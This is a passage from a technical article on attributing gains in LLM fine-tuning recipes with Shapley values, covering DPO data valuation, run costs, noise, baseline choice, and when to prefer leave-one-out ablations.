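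Ho and Besiroglu's team anticipated part of this objection, warning that some recent methods might bring little benefit at small scale. They also warned that scaling and new algorithms arrived together in their data, which makes their effects hard to separate. Versions of their formula in which the benefits of scale could change over time fitted the data about equally well, so the percentages are best read as describing one fitted formula.

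### Shapley values in fine-tuning

Shapley-style ablations of fine-tuning tricks are hard to find. The closest case divides credit among datasets. In *Data Valuation for LLM Fine-Tuning*, Tamine, Sakhi and Heymann (2025) used DPO to train a 135-million-parameter model separately on each of four sources of preference data, then estimated the results for all 16 combinations from those four runs.

The shortcut relies on a property of DPO. If training on one dataset after another runs to convergence each time, the rewards learned from the datasets add up. The model for a combination $S$ then follows from the separate models $\pi_\ell$ and the starting model $\pi_0$:

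$$\log\pi_S(y\mid x)=\sum_{\ell\in S}\log\pi_\ell(y\mid x)+(1-|S|)\log\pi_0(y\mid x)+\text{constant}$$

The team combined the small sets of LoRA weights trained for each source. Two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, scored the answers to 128 prompts. ShareGPT data had the highest Shapley value for helpfulness and a slightly positive one for harmlessness. Evol-Instruct data also made the model more helpful but had the most negative value for harmlessness.

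The method saves a lot of computation by assuming that the datasets don't interact during training, so any interactions it finds come from the scoring or the way the weights combine. Real runs stop before convergence, and Tamine and colleagues leave testing the assumption in practice to future work. The shortcut also doesn't extend to most tricks, since length normalization or a new optimizer changes how the model learns from every dataset.

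Other studies have run every combination, but with players other than training tricks. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports 768 training runs on arithmetic problems, covering all 256 combinations of eight data groups with three seeds each. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) swaps the planning, reasoning and other modules of a language model agent in all combinations. The same experiment could in principle be run with five changes to GRPO.

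### Cost, noise and unrealistic combinations

The main obstacle is the number of runs, which reaches 1,024 for ten tricks. A team can reduce this number by sampling some of the orders in which tricks can be added. Rozemberczki and colleagues describe a variant that pairs each random order with its reverse. If no interaction involves more than two tricks, a single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values, because each trick comes after every other trick exactly once. In the invented benchmark, the orders A, B, C and C, B, A give B gains of 0 and 7, which average to its Shapley value of 3.5. Running one order and its reverse takes $2k$ runs for $k$ tricks, or 14 for seven tricks.

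The estimates from those 14 runs are noisy, however. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, each estimated value has a standard error of σ. For five tricks, an order and its reverse take 10 runs. The 16-run fractional design described earlier halves the standard error under the same assumption about interactions, so it is the better use of compute when noise is the main concern.

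Even with a complete set of 32 runs, a Shapley value has a larger standard error than a main effect (0.46σ versus 0.35σ) because a few runs carry much of the weight. The baseline and the full recipe each have a weight of one fifth in every trick's value, so it makes sense to run those two with extra seeds.

Using small models and short runs instead takes less compute, but may give the wrong answer. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, some interactions between data groups changed sign during training. Approximations that avoid retraining are riskier still. *TopoSHAP* (2026) calculates Shapley values for six components of a neural network in two ways: by retraining all 64 combinations, and by switching components off in a single trained model. The correlation between the two sets of values was only 0.23, although differences in data and scoring explain some of the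 gap. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) replaces repeated fine-tuning with kernel regression, which behaves similarly and needs much less compute. It was designed to value training examples, and it isn't clear how it would represent a change of optimizer.

Shapley values depend on the choice of baseline, and more compute can't solve that problem. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a model uses a person's height, weight and gender. With a baseline of zero for every input, being male has a value of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, although the model and the person are the same. In training, the baseline is whichever recipe counts as plain. If that is length-normalized DPO, mixing gets credit for the full 3.18 points instead of 0.74. A weak baseline run also inflates every trick's credit. Replacing the plain DPO score of 41.88 with the further-tuned 43.65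 lowers both tricks' values by 0.89 and makes mixing's slightly negative.

Shapley values also include combinations that nobody would use. For example, six of VAPO's seven changes add almost nothing without the seventh, early training of the value network. Each of the six comes before the value training in half of all orders, where it would get little or no credit. A team that will always train the value network first should include that training in the baseline and divide only the remaining gain. The Shapley values then apply only to recipes with early value training, but those are the ones the team would use.

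### Choosing a measure

The leave-one-out result is the right number for deciding whether to drop one part of a recipe, because it measures the effect of that change. A high Shapley value is not a reason to keep a part if the recipe already includes a substitute for it. Deciding whether to drop two parts requires a training run without both.

The Shapley value is suited to assigning credit, such as deciding how much of a recipe's improvement to attribute to each idea, or which line of research has produced gains. It does not depend on the order in which the tricks were discovered, and the tricks' values add up to the whole gain. Anyone who reports Shapley values should state the baseline, the other tricks and the scale, and list the interactions beside the values.

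Shapley values predict new combinations poorly. Adding each RainbowPO value to the baseline predicts 46.71 for length normalization alone and 42.62 for mixing alone. Both predictions are 2.44 points too high, which is half the interaction. Using separate terms for single tricks and pairs avoids this error, and in Sengupta's experiment these terms predict a result for each of the 16 recipes outside the main design. Those predictions also need checking, since the one for the gate alone was clearly wrong.
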